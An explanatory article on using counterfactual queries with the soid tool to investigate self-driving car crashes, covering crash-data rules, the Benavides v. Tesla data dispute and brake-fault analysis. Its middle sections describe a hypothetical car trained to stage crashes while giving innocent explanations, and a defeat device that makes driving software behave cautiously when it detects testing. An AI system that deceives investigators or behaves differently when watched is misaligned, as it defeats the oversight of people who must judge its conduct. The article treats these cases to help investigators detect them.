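# Counterfactual questioning of self-driving cars in crash investigations: what can be established about why the car moved

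## What an investigator needs to know about a self-driving car's decision

Counterfactual questioning is a method for investigating crashes that involve self-driving cars. An investigator takes the program that drove the car, together with its logs, picks one moment before the crash, and tries to work out what the program decided then and what it would have decided had the scene been different. The idea comes from cross-examination, where a lawyer can ask a human driver what she saw, why she pulled out, and whether she would have pulled out if the other car had not been signalling. A program cannot testify, but an investigator with the right tools can work out what its instructions would produce in a scene that never happened.

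The fullest version of the method is soid, a software tool from computer scientists and a legal scholar at Yale University and Graz University of Technology. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2024) introduces it with a simulated crash. A self-driving car approaches an intersection while another car approaches from its left. The self-driving car's software registers the other car's right-turn signal as on. Where traffic keeps to the right, a car that comes from the left and turns right enters the road the self-driving car is leaving, so their paths would not cross. The self-driving car enters the intersection without the right of way, the other car goes straight on, and the two collide.

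The self-driving car lacked the right of way, so Judson and colleagues treat it as culpable from the start. To determine how culpable it is, they need to know why it moved. They leave open whether the other car's indicator was really flashing, but this matters less than one might expect.

### From sensors to motion

The driving software turns sensor data and stored information into driving decisions. For a program, deciding means writing a value, such as move = 1, into a variable that records the result of its calculation. Engineers commonly divide the process from sensing to motion into stages, and errors can occur at each stage.

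| Stage | What happens there | A possible failure at the intersection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | The software turns camera, radar and laser readings into a list of objects with positions, speeds and signals | A reflection passes for a flashing indicator |
| Prediction | The software estimates where each object will go next | The indicator is on, but the software gives too little weight to drivers who forget to cancel it |
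| Planning | The software picks a path and a speed | The software accepts too small a gap, or ignores the right of way |
| Command | The software sends orders to the brakes, motor and steering | An order to hold the brakes arrives late or corrupted |
| Brakes, motor and steering | The hardware carries out the orders | Brake pressure drops and the car rolls forward |

Some real cars use a single neural network for several of these stages. A fault can also arise in the connection between two parts that each work properly. Judson and colleagues built a small example of such a fault in a program that estimates health risks. The program is written for weight in kilograms and height in metres, but it receives pounds and inches. Every component works as its designer intended, but the program still puts many people in the wrong risk group.

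An error that contributes to a crash can also come from outside the car. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint of the soid paper, describes a pedestrian who crosses against the signal behind a turning truck. A roadside system that manages the intersection mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car's own sensors later detect the pedestrian and classify them correctly, but too late for the car to avoid the crash.

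An investigator who asks why the car moved is asking at least two questions. The first, the command question, is whether the software commanded the movement. An investigator answers it by comparing the software's commands with the car's actual movement. If the software commanded the car to stay still and the car rolled forward anyway, the software made no decision to move, and the investigation should turn to the brakes, the motor or the wiring.

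The command question is whether the software ordered the movement, which is easy to confuse with whether the software perceived the road correctly. Suppose the indicator was off, but a reflection made the camera detect it as on, and the software ordered the car to move because of that error. The answer to the command question is still yes. A yes therefore rules out very little about perception or prediction, and it leaves open whether the order was a sensible response to the information the software had.

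### Three readings of the same act

If the software did command the movement, the investigator still needs to know what purpose the command is consistent with. Judson and colleagues point out that the crash at the intersection is consistent with three very different cars.

- A **reasonable** car drove carefully. It went ahead because the other car appeared to be turning off, as many human drivers would have done.
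- An **impatient** car drove with reckless indifference to the risk of a crash. The turn signal made no difference.
- A **pathological** car drove so as to cause collisions when the chance arose, while avoiding blatant offences such as swerving into oncoming traffic.

Judson and colleagues suggest in the preprint that the last kind of car, though it sounds far-fetched, might be staging crashes for insurance fraud.

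An investigator can't tell the three cars apart by what they do, because each meets the same scene and enters the intersection. Having the software print a reason for each decision might not help either. Judson and colleagues observe that the reasonable car and the pathological car could give exactly the same reason: moving straight ahead would probably not cause a crash, so it brings the car closer to its goal.

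A car built to cause crashes can also give that reason, because "goal" means something different for each car. The reasonable car's goal is to reach its destination, while the pathological car's is to collide with another car. The other car appeared to be about to turn away, so a pathological car would have seen no chance of a collision at this intersection. According to the preprint, a pathological car with no such opportunity would move on, which here means driving straight ahead. If the car was pathological, it therefore crashed by mistake, which is odd but consistent with the reason it gave. A longer explanation would not obviously help, because people who build a car to stage accidents have every reason to make its explanations sound innocent.

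The cars do differ in how they would have behaved in other scenes. If the reasonable car moved because of the signal, removing the signal should change its decision but not the impatient car's.

### Why the law asks, and what it can ask of a program

Purpose matters legally because the law treats the same injury differently depending on how it came about. Judson and colleagues quote Oliver Wendell Holmes, the US Supreme Court justice: "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." A human driver who convinces a jury that a crash was an unforeseeable accident may be treated more leniently than one who was negligent or who meant to hit the other car. If the law punishes causing a harm unintentionally, it almost always punishes causing it intentionally too, usually with the heaviest penalties available for that harm.

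This argument is deliberately broad because the law on automated decisions is still taking shape, and existing bodies of law vary greatly in how much weight they give to intention and negligence. None of the three labels implies a particular legal outcome.

Liability would in any case fall on people and firms. The relevant party here is the responsible company, meaning whoever built or runs the driving software and can grant access to it. Judson and colleagues think it natural to start by holding such a company answerable for its software roughly as an employer is answerable for staff. In a companion paper, *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues call it plausible that makers of machines that harm intentionally should face a higher standard than makers of machines that harm negligently or by accident. That is a guess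 about rules that nobody had yet written. The soid paper also raises, without answering, the hard question of what should happen if a bug makes a car behave like the pathological one while every document in the company's files shows that the engineers wanted a safe car.

Describing a car's purpose does not require crediting the car with a mind. Purpose here means functional intention, which is the purpose consistent with a system's pattern of decisions, whatever is or isn't going on inside. Judson and colleagues, who compare present-day decision software to "fancy toasters", argue that courts already do something similar with people. Courts cannot replay a defendant's thoughts, so they establish what the defendant did and judge whether those facts fit purposeful behaviour.

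The comparison is only partly fair, because a court can also read a defendant's messages and look for a motive. A car has neither, although the company that built it may have both. Showing that an act is consistent with a purpose is also weak evidence of that purpose, since the one act in the intersection crash was consistent with three. The reliability of a finding of functional intention therefore depends on the range of decisions it is based on.

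Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe some older kinds of AI that derive their decisions from explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions, so an investigator can read the intention in the code. Software that has learned to drive by trial and error contains no such list. They therefore use "intention" in a restricted sense, to mean the state of the world that a system plans towards, and look for evidence of it in behaviour. They ask how close the car's driving came to the driving that would have made the collision most likely, and how much the car could have influenced the outcome. If a pedestrian steps out a metre in front of a moving car, every way of driving leads to much the same collision, so the collision is very weak evidence of purpose.

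So a single crash may not provide enough evidence for a verdict. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) applies this kind of test to a modelled car that hits a pedestrian. Based on the crash alone, the car had too little influence over the outcome for any verdict. After adding altered versions of the scene, the paper reported evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. It describes its cut-offs as "reasonable arbitrary choices", and different cut-offs could presumably have produced a different verdict.

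### What the car would have done, and what it might have done

A question about an altered scene is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns what would have been true if something had been different. Counterfactual statements behave differently from ordinary "if" statements about what did happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates this with the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows.

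In a crash investigation, a factual query concerns the scene in the logs, such as whether the software decided to move given what it registered at the intersection. A counterfactual query changes the scene, for example to find out whether the software would still have decided to move if the other car had not been signalling. The investigator asks both about the critical moment, which the soid paper writes as t*.

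These questions concern only the car's decision. Cano Córdoba and colleagues give examples of broader questions a traffic expert might ask after a car hits a pedestrian, such as what if the car had driven slower, the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or the road conditions had been different. Such questions naturally lead to whether the collision would still have happened. Answering that requires an environment model, which predicts how the road and the other road users would have reacted. soid does not use an environment model. It can show that the software would have ordered the car to wait, but not that waiting would have prevented a crash.

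Counterfactual questions can also be about what would have happened or, in a weaker form, what might have happened, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. In *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility* (1973), Lewis supposes that the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots. They might both have been French, but it doesn't follow that they would have been, since they could just as well both have been Italian. For Lewis, denying a "would" claim means making a "might" claim with the opposite outcome, so denying that the car would have moved means saying that it might not have.

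The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is disputed whether everyday English works like that, but the tool soid gives "would" and "might" fixed meanings. The investigator describes a family of scenarios, meaning all the altered scenes that one query covers, excluding the real scene. The investigator can then use a "would" query to check whether a decision follows in every scenario in the family, or a "might" query to check whether it follows in at least one.

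Suppose the family contains two scenes, one in which the other car signals left and one in which it does not signal. The answer to "Would the car have moved?" is yes only if the software decides to move in both scenes. The answer to "Might the car have stayed put?" is yes if the software decides to wait in either. If the car would have moved whatever the signal, then the signal did not cause it to move, which counts against the reasonable reading. Telling the impatient car from the pathological car takes further questions. Judson and colleagues tried such a sequence of questions on three simulated cars that they had trained to match the three readings.

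Lewis judges a counterfactual by the possibilities most similar to what actually happened. The preprint's only real departure from him is that it relies on the investigator to choose the right scenes. Judson and colleagues consider building in a measure of similarity, but they expect such measures to be extremely hard to define for large programs and complicated surroundings. An investigator who chooses scenes carelessly can get a correct answer that doesn't help the investigation.

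Judson and colleagues claim that questioning a car this way has one advantage over questioning a human driver, because the car cannot lie. That is true of the calculation, which works out what follows from the program as it stands. But soid assumes that the program and the logs both match the real crash. It does not protect against a doctored log, or against a company handing over a different version of the program from the one that was driving the car.

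## The records the questions depend on

Counterfactual questioning starts from the car's logs, so an investigator can ask only about a scene the car recorded well enough. Judson and colleagues turn each logged value into an equation, such as agent1_pos_x = 1.376 for the other car's position or agent1_signal = RIGHT for its indicator. A factual query needs an equation for every input variable, so that only the real scene satisfies them all. The command question also requires records of the software's commands and the car's movement.

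| Record | What the investigator can't establish without it |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs as the software perceived them | Which scene the software was responding to, for example whether it registered the indicator as on |
| Stored state | Whether the software was relying on something it had registered earlier |
| Decision variables | Whether a rerun of the program gives the decision the car really made |
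| Commands to the brakes, motor and steering | Whether the software ordered the movement |
| Measured wheel speed and brake pressure | Whether the car did what the software ordered |
| Synchronised clocks | Whether the order came before the movement or after it |
| Exact software version | What the software would have decided in an altered scene |
| Messages from roadside systems or remote staff | Whether a message from outside the car prompted the decision |

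Investigators need the record of perceived inputs even when they have video. A dashboard camera may show that the other car's indicator was off, but it can't show whether the software registered it as on.

Stored state is easy to overlook. In soid's model of a program, it is anything the software remembers from earlier readings, while the variables that describe the outside world hold only the latest readings. Suppose the software decided to move because the other car had been slowing down for two seconds. A log of only the latest readings would include the other car's speed at the critical moment, but not the fact that it had been slowing down.

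An investigator can sometimes work around a gap in the log by leaving the missing value open and asking whether the software would have decided to move whatever the value was. If so, the missing value made no difference to the decision. Judson and colleagues do something similar in their health-risk example, where they leave a person's weight open and ask whether any weight would put that person in the high-risk group. But if many values are missing, the answer is likely to be that the car might or might not have moved, which doesn't help the investigator much.

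An investigator who has the inputs, the stored state and the program can rerun the program to get the decision, and can use the logged decision variables to check the rerun. If the log contains move = 1 and the rerun gives move = 0, something is wrong with the log, the program, or the assumption that the same inputs always produce the same decision. soid relies on that assumption, but driving software that runs many calculations at once may not satisfy it, because the result can depend on which calculation finishes first.

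A car's computers can keep separate logs, so differences between their clocks matter. If the brake computer's clock is 0.3 seconds ahead of the driving computer's, a car that rolled forward 0.2 seconds before the software ordered it to move will appear to have moved 0.1 seconds after the order.

The software version has to include the decision model the car learned in training as well as the code that engineers wrote. Judson and colleagues built their reasonable, impatient and pathological cars on the same general code and changed only the learned model. An investigator with the right code and the wrong model could question the reasonable car when the impatient one had crashed.

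### What the rules require

The main US rule on crash data, 49 CFR Part 563, covers event data recorders (EDRs), which save readings such as speed, braking and throttle position from just before a crash. They save these readings only if the crash is severe enough to trigger them or sets off a restraint such as an airbag. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote the rule in 2006 and set the recording period at five seconds, with two readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second. At 60 mph, a car travels 44 feet between readings at the old rate and about 9 feet at the new one.

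The longer period is particularly useful for crashes at intersections. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) estimates that 20 seconds can capture up to 95 percent of the stages of crossing an intersection, including a rolling stop or a run red light. The same rule moves the original September 2027 deadline to September 2028, when the requirement will cover 25 percent of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles. Coverage will reach 100 percent in September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers.

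Manufacturers had argued that they needed more memory and larger power reserves, so that a car could still save the data if the crash cut its electricity. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the upgrade required only minor software changes and a little extra memory. NHTSA had estimated the cost at between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle, but it sided with the manufacturers on timing. One of its reasons was that Part 563 applies only to vehicles that have an EDR and doesn't require manufacturers to fit one, so a strict deadline might have led some to switch their recorders off.

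Even an upgraded EDR would supply only a small part of what the table above lists. It records how the car moved and braked, which helps with the command question, but the rule doesn't require a record of what the driving software perceived or decided. An investigator could learn from the EDR that the car accelerated into the intersection, but not whether the software had registered a turn signal.

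Another kind of recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), stores timestamped flags that show when a human was in control and when the automated system was. An engineering group from the IEEE, a standards body, asked NHTSA to adopt the IEEE's standard for these recorders as part of the 2026 rule. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond what it had proposed, and it continues to treat EDRs and DSSADs as separate systems. It is taking part in United Nations talks on a global regulation for automated driving, which may include DSSAD requirements.

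Investigators need to know who was driving to decide whose conduct to examine. But that doesn't explain the conduct, because the reasonable, impatient and pathological cars would all leave the same flag in the recorder, showing only that the software was in control.

Rules elsewhere also focus heavily on who was driving. UN Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for cars that can keep their own lane in traffic, requires a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). This recorder logs events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. It must also identify the software version present at each event, which would help an investigator find the right program. China published a mandatory national standard for automated-driving data recorders in 2024.

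The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more with investigative powers. It provides for inspectors to investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame, and it lets regulators demand information from the companies behind self-driving cars. In the US, a separate NHTSA order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. These reports alert the regulator to crashes, but they aren't logs that an investigator can query.

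### Benavides v. Tesla

The responsible company therefore chooses whether to collect much of the data an investigator would want, and knows how to find it. *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case in a Florida federal court, shows what can go wrong. The car had only driver assistance, so its driver was supposed to supervise it, but the dispute over its data could just as easily arise with a self-driving car.

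On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, which can control a car's speed and steering. The law firm Hanson Bridgett says he approached a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing light while reaching for a phone he had dropped. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through the intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood by their parked truck.

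The missing data was a file known inside Tesla as a collision snapshot. Electrek (2025), an electric-vehicle news site that drew on the trial transcript, reported that the car packed sensor video, EDR data and messages from its internal network into a single file and uploaded it to Tesla within about three minutes. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, reported that Tesla's server then sent the car an automatic confirmation and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice for Teslas. A software engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server's copy too.

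About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician put some data on a thumb drive and told the investigator it was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the Autopilot computer had transmitted data during the visit.

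Switching the computer on was a serious risk. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that power starts automatic processes, which can include software updates. These could have overwritten the snapshot. An update could also have replaced the software version that was running during the crash, and investigators could then not have tested what that version would have done in a different scene.

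The plaintiffs spent years trying to get the snapshot from Tesla, which said it didn't have it. In 2024 they recovered the two computers from the Highway Patrol and brought in a hacker known as greentheonly. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but he objected strongly. The two sides then agreed on terms for him to extract the data. In October he searched a forensic copy of the computer and within minutes found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

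Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. That is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony about deletion, unless another copy survived. By Tesla's own account, a snapshot should normally be easy to find. According to an April 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), Tesla explained that it indexes each snapshot by the ID of the car's Autopilot computer and later by a trip ID, and can search for either.

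The hacker used the data to make an annotated video, which the jury saw. In one frame the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away, and in a later frame it detects a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At a steady 62 mph, the car would have covered those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The software plans a path straight through Angulo's truck, where the couple were standing.

Both sides said the video supported them. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Joel Smith, Tesla's lawyer, argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. Both could be right, since an attentive driver might have seen the end of the road well before the software detected the truck. The snapshot is good evidence of what the software perceived and planned. An investigator would also need the program to find out what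 the software would have planned in other circumstances, such as if the truck had been parked elsewhere.

Smith admitted that Tesla had been "clumsy" with the data but denied that it had acted improperly. He told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" evidence that helped its own case. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it. Electrek went further than the court and accused the company of years of deception.

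In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main theories of defective design: that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and that its system for keeping drivers attentive was inadequate. According to Fortune (2025), Judge Bloom had allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages because a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life". The recklessness at issue was the company's, so the plaintiffs did not have to show that the software was reckless in the way the impatient car is.

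People disagree about whether the missing data influenced the jury. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a significant effect. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the experts Koopman and Nelson discussed the data, but neither suggested that the alleged deletion had increased the award. They put more emphasis on the two design problems.

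Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car, according to Curley (2026) in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The Washington Legal Foundation supports Tesla, arguing in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The plaintiffs replied in September 2026 that the jury had enough evidence to find that defects led to the crash and that Autopilot's marketing had misled McGee about its safety, according to Curley (2026) in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*. The court has not yet ruled. These arguments are about fault and punishment, so the court's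 decision may do little to clarify what crash data a company has to keep.

### Access to the company's program

In the US, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, which NHTSA cites, makes the data in an EDR the property of the car's owner or lessee and lets other people read it only in certain circumstances. But the responsible company may treat the program that drove the car as a trade secret. Outsiders may also find it harder to recover a car's fuller logs without the company's help. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening its controls, and that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today.

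soid does need the company to grant access to the program, but the investigator doesn't have to read it. She only has to know what the input variables and decision variables mean, for example that move = 1 is a decision to go. In principle a neutral expert could hold the program and run queries on the investigator's behalf. This would protect most of the company's secrets, though not all of them, since someone who asks enough well-chosen questions can learn a lot about how the software makes decisions.

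Judson and colleagues also mention zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to prove that its program produces move = 1 from the logged inputs while keeping the program secret. They describe this as a promising use of their factual queries, but they did not build it.

### Whether the log and the program are genuine

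An investigator who obtains a log and a program still has to ask whether they are the right ones, because soid assumes that they are. Judson and colleagues suggest that accountable logging and verifiable computation could support this assumption, but soid includes neither.

A tamper-evident log is one in which outsiders can detect later changes. A common design relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing the data even slightly produces a completely different fingerprint. The car calculates the fingerprint h of each log entry e from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

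h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i)

If someone later edits entry 500 so that the other car appears to have been signalling, fingerprint 500 no longer matches its entry, and every later fingerprint is wrong too. A company that controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the car would need to send its latest fingerprint regularly to someone the company doesn't control, such as a regulator. The regulator would need little storage for the fingerprints and would learn almost nothing about the journey from them.

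The confirmation message in the Benavides case happened to serve a similar purpose, because it proved that Tesla had received a snapshot the company said it didn't have. Neither a message like that nor a chain of fingerprints can recover lost data, and a tamper-evident log can't show that an entry was false when the car wrote it.

Fingerprints can identify programs too. If a company registers the fingerprint of its driving software, including the learned model, before the car goes on the road, an investigator can check it against the program the company hands over after a crash. A match proves that the company handed over the registered program, but not that the car was running it.

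Investigators can rerun the program on the logged inputs to see whether it reproduces the logged decision, but a match is weak evidence that this program was driving the car. All three cars decide to move in the real scene, so a company whose impatient car had crashed could hand over the reasonable car's program and pass the test. The wrong program would be much less likely to pass a rerun of the whole journey, because two programs that drive differently will probably disagree somewhere along the way, but that test requires a detailed log of the entire trip.

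Verifiable computation offers a stronger link between the program and its decisions. Each time the software makes a decision, the computer also produces a short mathematical proof that the registered program gives that decision on those inputs. An investigator can check the proof without rerunning the program. The main obstacle is that producing a proof generally takes far more computing than the original calculation, and driving software makes many decisions a second. Producing the proof only after a crash would take less computing, but it would show only what the registered program does with the logged inputs and would not establish which program was running in the car.

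Judson and colleagues also worry about defeat devices, which are hidden features that make a product behave differently when it is being tested. The term is familiar from emissions scandals, in which cars polluted less when their software detected a laboratory test. Suppose the driving software reads a variable called diagnostic, which equals 1 when an engineer has plugged in a test cable, and the car drives cautiously whenever diagnostic = 1. Anyone who tests the car with the cable attached will see only cautious driving.

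soid analyses the program's instructions, so it is harder to fool than a test drive. If the investigator uses the value logged on the road, diagnostic = 0, or leaves the value open, soid will take the reckless instructions into account. The trick can still work if the investigator sets diagnostic to 1 by mistake, or if the company removes the switch and the reckless instructions before handing the program over. A registered fingerprint would expose the removal, as long as the company had registered the version with the switch still in it.

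## Telling a commanded movement from a brake failure or other fault

Once an investigator has a log and a program she has reason to trust, she can ask whether the software decided to move. soid answers this with a factual query. The investigator fixes every input variable, including the stored state, at its logged value for the critical moment, and asks whether the program then sets move = 1. Judson and colleagues write the query as a pair:

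q = (φ, move = 1)

Here φ stands for all the logged values together. They leave the program only one way to run, so the investigator would get the same answer by running the program on the logged inputs. The more complex parts of soid, which a later section explains, are needed only when the investigator asks about a changed scene.

soid still has an advantage over an ordinary test run, because the investigator can ask about any variable in the program and not just its final output. She could ask, for example, whether the software set move = 1 while an internal variable still held a request to brake.

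A factual query also spans the time between the moment of the inputs and the moment by which the software records its decision. soid holds the outside inputs constant during that time. If the car refreshes its sensor readings every 0.1 seconds and the software takes 0.3 seconds to decide, the real inputs will have changed before the decision, and a single query won't reproduce what happened. The investigator would have to go through the refreshes one at a time, carrying the stored state forward.

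### What a yes confirms

In their intersection example, Judson and colleagues take a yes as confirming that the car "chose to move" and ruling out, for example, a brake failure. A yes does confirm the choice if the log and the program are the right ones, but the query alone doesn't rule out a brake failure.

The query uses the program and its inputs, and its answer concerns a decision variable. It doesn't take brake pressure or wheel speed into account unless the software reads them. The query would give the same answer for a car with working brakes and a car with a severed brake line if their software had the same inputs. This matters little in the simulated crash, because that case study doesn't involve a faulty brake, but an investigator of a real crash can't assume the brakes worked.

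Suppose a car is waiting at a stop line on a slight downhill slope. Its brake pressure starts to fall at 9.6 seconds, the car is rolling by 9.8 seconds, and the software sets move = 1 at 10.0 seconds. A factual query at 10.0 seconds returns yes, but the car had already left the line because of its brakes. Without the brake fault, the command would still have moved it 0.2 seconds later. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one cause produces the result before another sufficient cause can. Both the brake fault and the command matter, since a mechanic would want to know about the brakes and a lawyer about the decision.

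A brake fault can cause the software's decision to move. If weak brakes let a car slide two metres past the stop line, the software may decide that clearing the intersection is safer than sitting in the path of traffic. The answer to the factual query at that moment is yes, and the decision may be sensible. To find out why the car was past the line, the investigator would have to look several seconds earlier, when the software ordered the car to stop and it didn't.

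An answer of no also leaves the cause uncertain. It shows that this program, given these inputs, would not have commanded the car to move. If the car moved anyway, one possible explanation is a brake failure, and another is that the company handed over the wrong version of the program.

### Four values to compare

To separate these possibilities, an investigator can compare four values for the same moment:

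- the decision she gets by rerunning the program, or **recomputed decision**
- the decision in the car's log, or **logged decision**
- the order that reached the brakes, motor and steering, or **command sent**
- what the car physically did, or **measured motion**

This comparison is an inference from the definitions of Judson and colleagues, who don't propose it themselves. Their definitions separate the program's inputs from its decisions and leave out the car's physical response. If all four values match, showing that the car was meant to move and did, the software commanded the movement. If two neighbouring values differ, the investigator knows roughly where to look for the fault.

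| Values that disagree | What the break suggests | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recomputed decision and logged decision | Wrong software version, incomplete inputs, or a program that can give different results on the same inputs | The rerun gives move = 0, but the log contains move = 1 |
| Logged decision and command sent | Another system overrode the decision, or the connection between two parts failed | The log contains move = 0, but the motor received an order to accelerate |
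| Command sent and measured motion | Faulty brakes, motor or steering, or an outside cause such as a slope, ice or a push | The brakes received an order to hold, but the car rolled forward |

Comparing only the rerun with the car's motion, without checking the logged decision and the orders sent to the motor and brakes, can suggest a brake failure that didn't happen or hide a fault that did. If the rerun gives move = 0 and the car moved, the cause appears to be a brake failure. But if the log contains move = 1 and the motor received an order to accelerate, the brakes did not fail and the investigator probably has the wrong program. If the rerun gives move = 1 and the car moved, the rerun and the motion agree, even if the log contains move = 0 and the brakes received an order to hold. In that case there are two problems to explain, one with the program or its inputs and one with the car's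 response.

Even when nothing has malfunctioned, a separate emergency braking system may stop a car that its driving software has commanded to move, and a remote operator may be able to do the same. The investigator needs to know which other systems or people could control the brakes and motor, and whether any of them did.

A mismatch between the command and the motion is harder to interpret, because cars don't respond instantly. Brakes take time to build up pressure, so a car that keeps rolling briefly after a command to stop may be working normally. Investigators can compare the delay with earlier stops on the same journey. If the car usually began to slow 0.2 seconds after the command but this time took 0.9 seconds, something had changed.

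Other measurements help to narrow down the cause:

- Low brake pressure after an order to hold points to the hydraulics.
- Normal pressure with the wheels still turning could mean worn brake pads, or a slope or push too strong for the brakes to resist.
- Normal pressure with the wheels locked, while the car continues to move, suggests ice.
- A sharp jolt just before the car started moving suggests that something hit it.

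Wheel-speed sensors can mislead on ice because they read zero when a car slides with its wheels locked. The investigator needs a second measure of motion, such as accelerometer or satellite positioning data.

### When the brakes partly work

The example of a car that should have stayed still and rolled is fairly simple, because any sustained movement is wrong. A car that is already moving may have brakes that work, but not well enough. The distance d that a car needs to stop from speed v, at a steady deceleration a, is:

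d = v² / 2a

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s, or about 18 mph, when its software commands a deceleration of 6 m/s². If the brakes deliver it, the car stops in 64 / 12 = 5.3 metres. If a fault limits them to 2 m/s², the car needs 64 / 4 = 16 metres, and it is still travelling at about 6.5 m/s after 5.3 metres, where it should have stopped. These figures are illustrative and ignore the delay before the brakes take hold.

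A log that contains only move = 0 would look the same in both cases. To detect a partial failure, the investigator needs to know how much braking the software ordered and how much the car achieved.

Partial failures also make it harder to blame either the software or the brakes alone. If a parked truck is four metres ahead when the software commands the same 6 m/s², the car hits it at 4 m/s with working brakes and at about 6.9 m/s with the faulty ones. A moving car's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so the impact with faulty brakes has three times the energy. An investigator who concluded only that the software had braked too late would be right, but would miss the brake fault, which accounts for two-thirds of the energy in that impact.

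### Commands that come from a mistake

All four values can agree even when the movement results from an error, such as the software mistaking a reflection for a turn signal. Investigators should therefore check the logged inputs against evidence from outside the software, such as a dashboard camera or the other car's recorder. An error of this kind occurred in San Francisco in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi's software misjudged a collision and commanded the car to pull over with a pedestrian underneath.

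If outside evidence contradicts an input, the investigator can correct that input and ask what the software would have done. Suppose the software registered the indicator as on, but the camera shows that it was off. If the software would have waited with the signal set to off, the perception error changed its decision. If it would have moved anyway, the error did not affect the decision.

Bugs inside the program can be harder to spot, as in soid's health-risk example, where a program written for metric units receives pounds and inches. Judson and colleagues built the program around a decision tree, which sorts cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, and trained the tree on health data from Pima Indians. The surrounding code calculates one of the tree's inputs, body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.

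Someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 68 inches tall has a BMI of about 38, which doctors class as obese. Dividing pounds by square inches gives 0.054 instead. The tree then correctly follows the branch for that number, which is the one for people with a very low BMI.

Judson and colleagues used a factual query in soid to confirm that the program had put one such person, whose logged weight was 249.973, in the low-risk group. They then asked whether any weight would have led to a high-risk result, and found that one would. When a query like this succeeds, soid also supplies an example. If the example is a weight no human could have, the investigator has good reason to check the units. The 68-inch person would have to weigh about 176,000 pounds to get a BMI of 38 from the faulty formula.

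An investigator who examined only the decision tree would find nothing wrong, because the tree itself is correct. Judson and colleagues therefore analyse the code "as it runs", including the steps that prepare the inputs and process the result. Many other counterfactual methods examine only the learned model and would miss the bug.

The same thing could happen in a car. If one part of the software measures a gap as 30 feet and another part reads it as 30 metres, the gap will seem more than three times as long as it is. The planner might then enter a gap that is dangerously short. If both parts belong to the program soid examines, its analysis would include the mistake. But if a separate sensor computer makes the error and sends only the number 30, the log will contain an ordinary input. soid will correctly work out what the software does with that input, but its analysis won't include the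 mistake, which happened outside the program.

### Unintended acceleration in Toyotas

Investigators have been trying for decades to tell a commanded movement from a fault in human-driven cars. The usual term is unintended acceleration, which NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) defines as any acceleration that the driver did not purposely cause. According to the National Academies, this report was the agency's most comprehensive on the subject since the "Silver Book", a study NHTSA had sponsored more than 20 years earlier.

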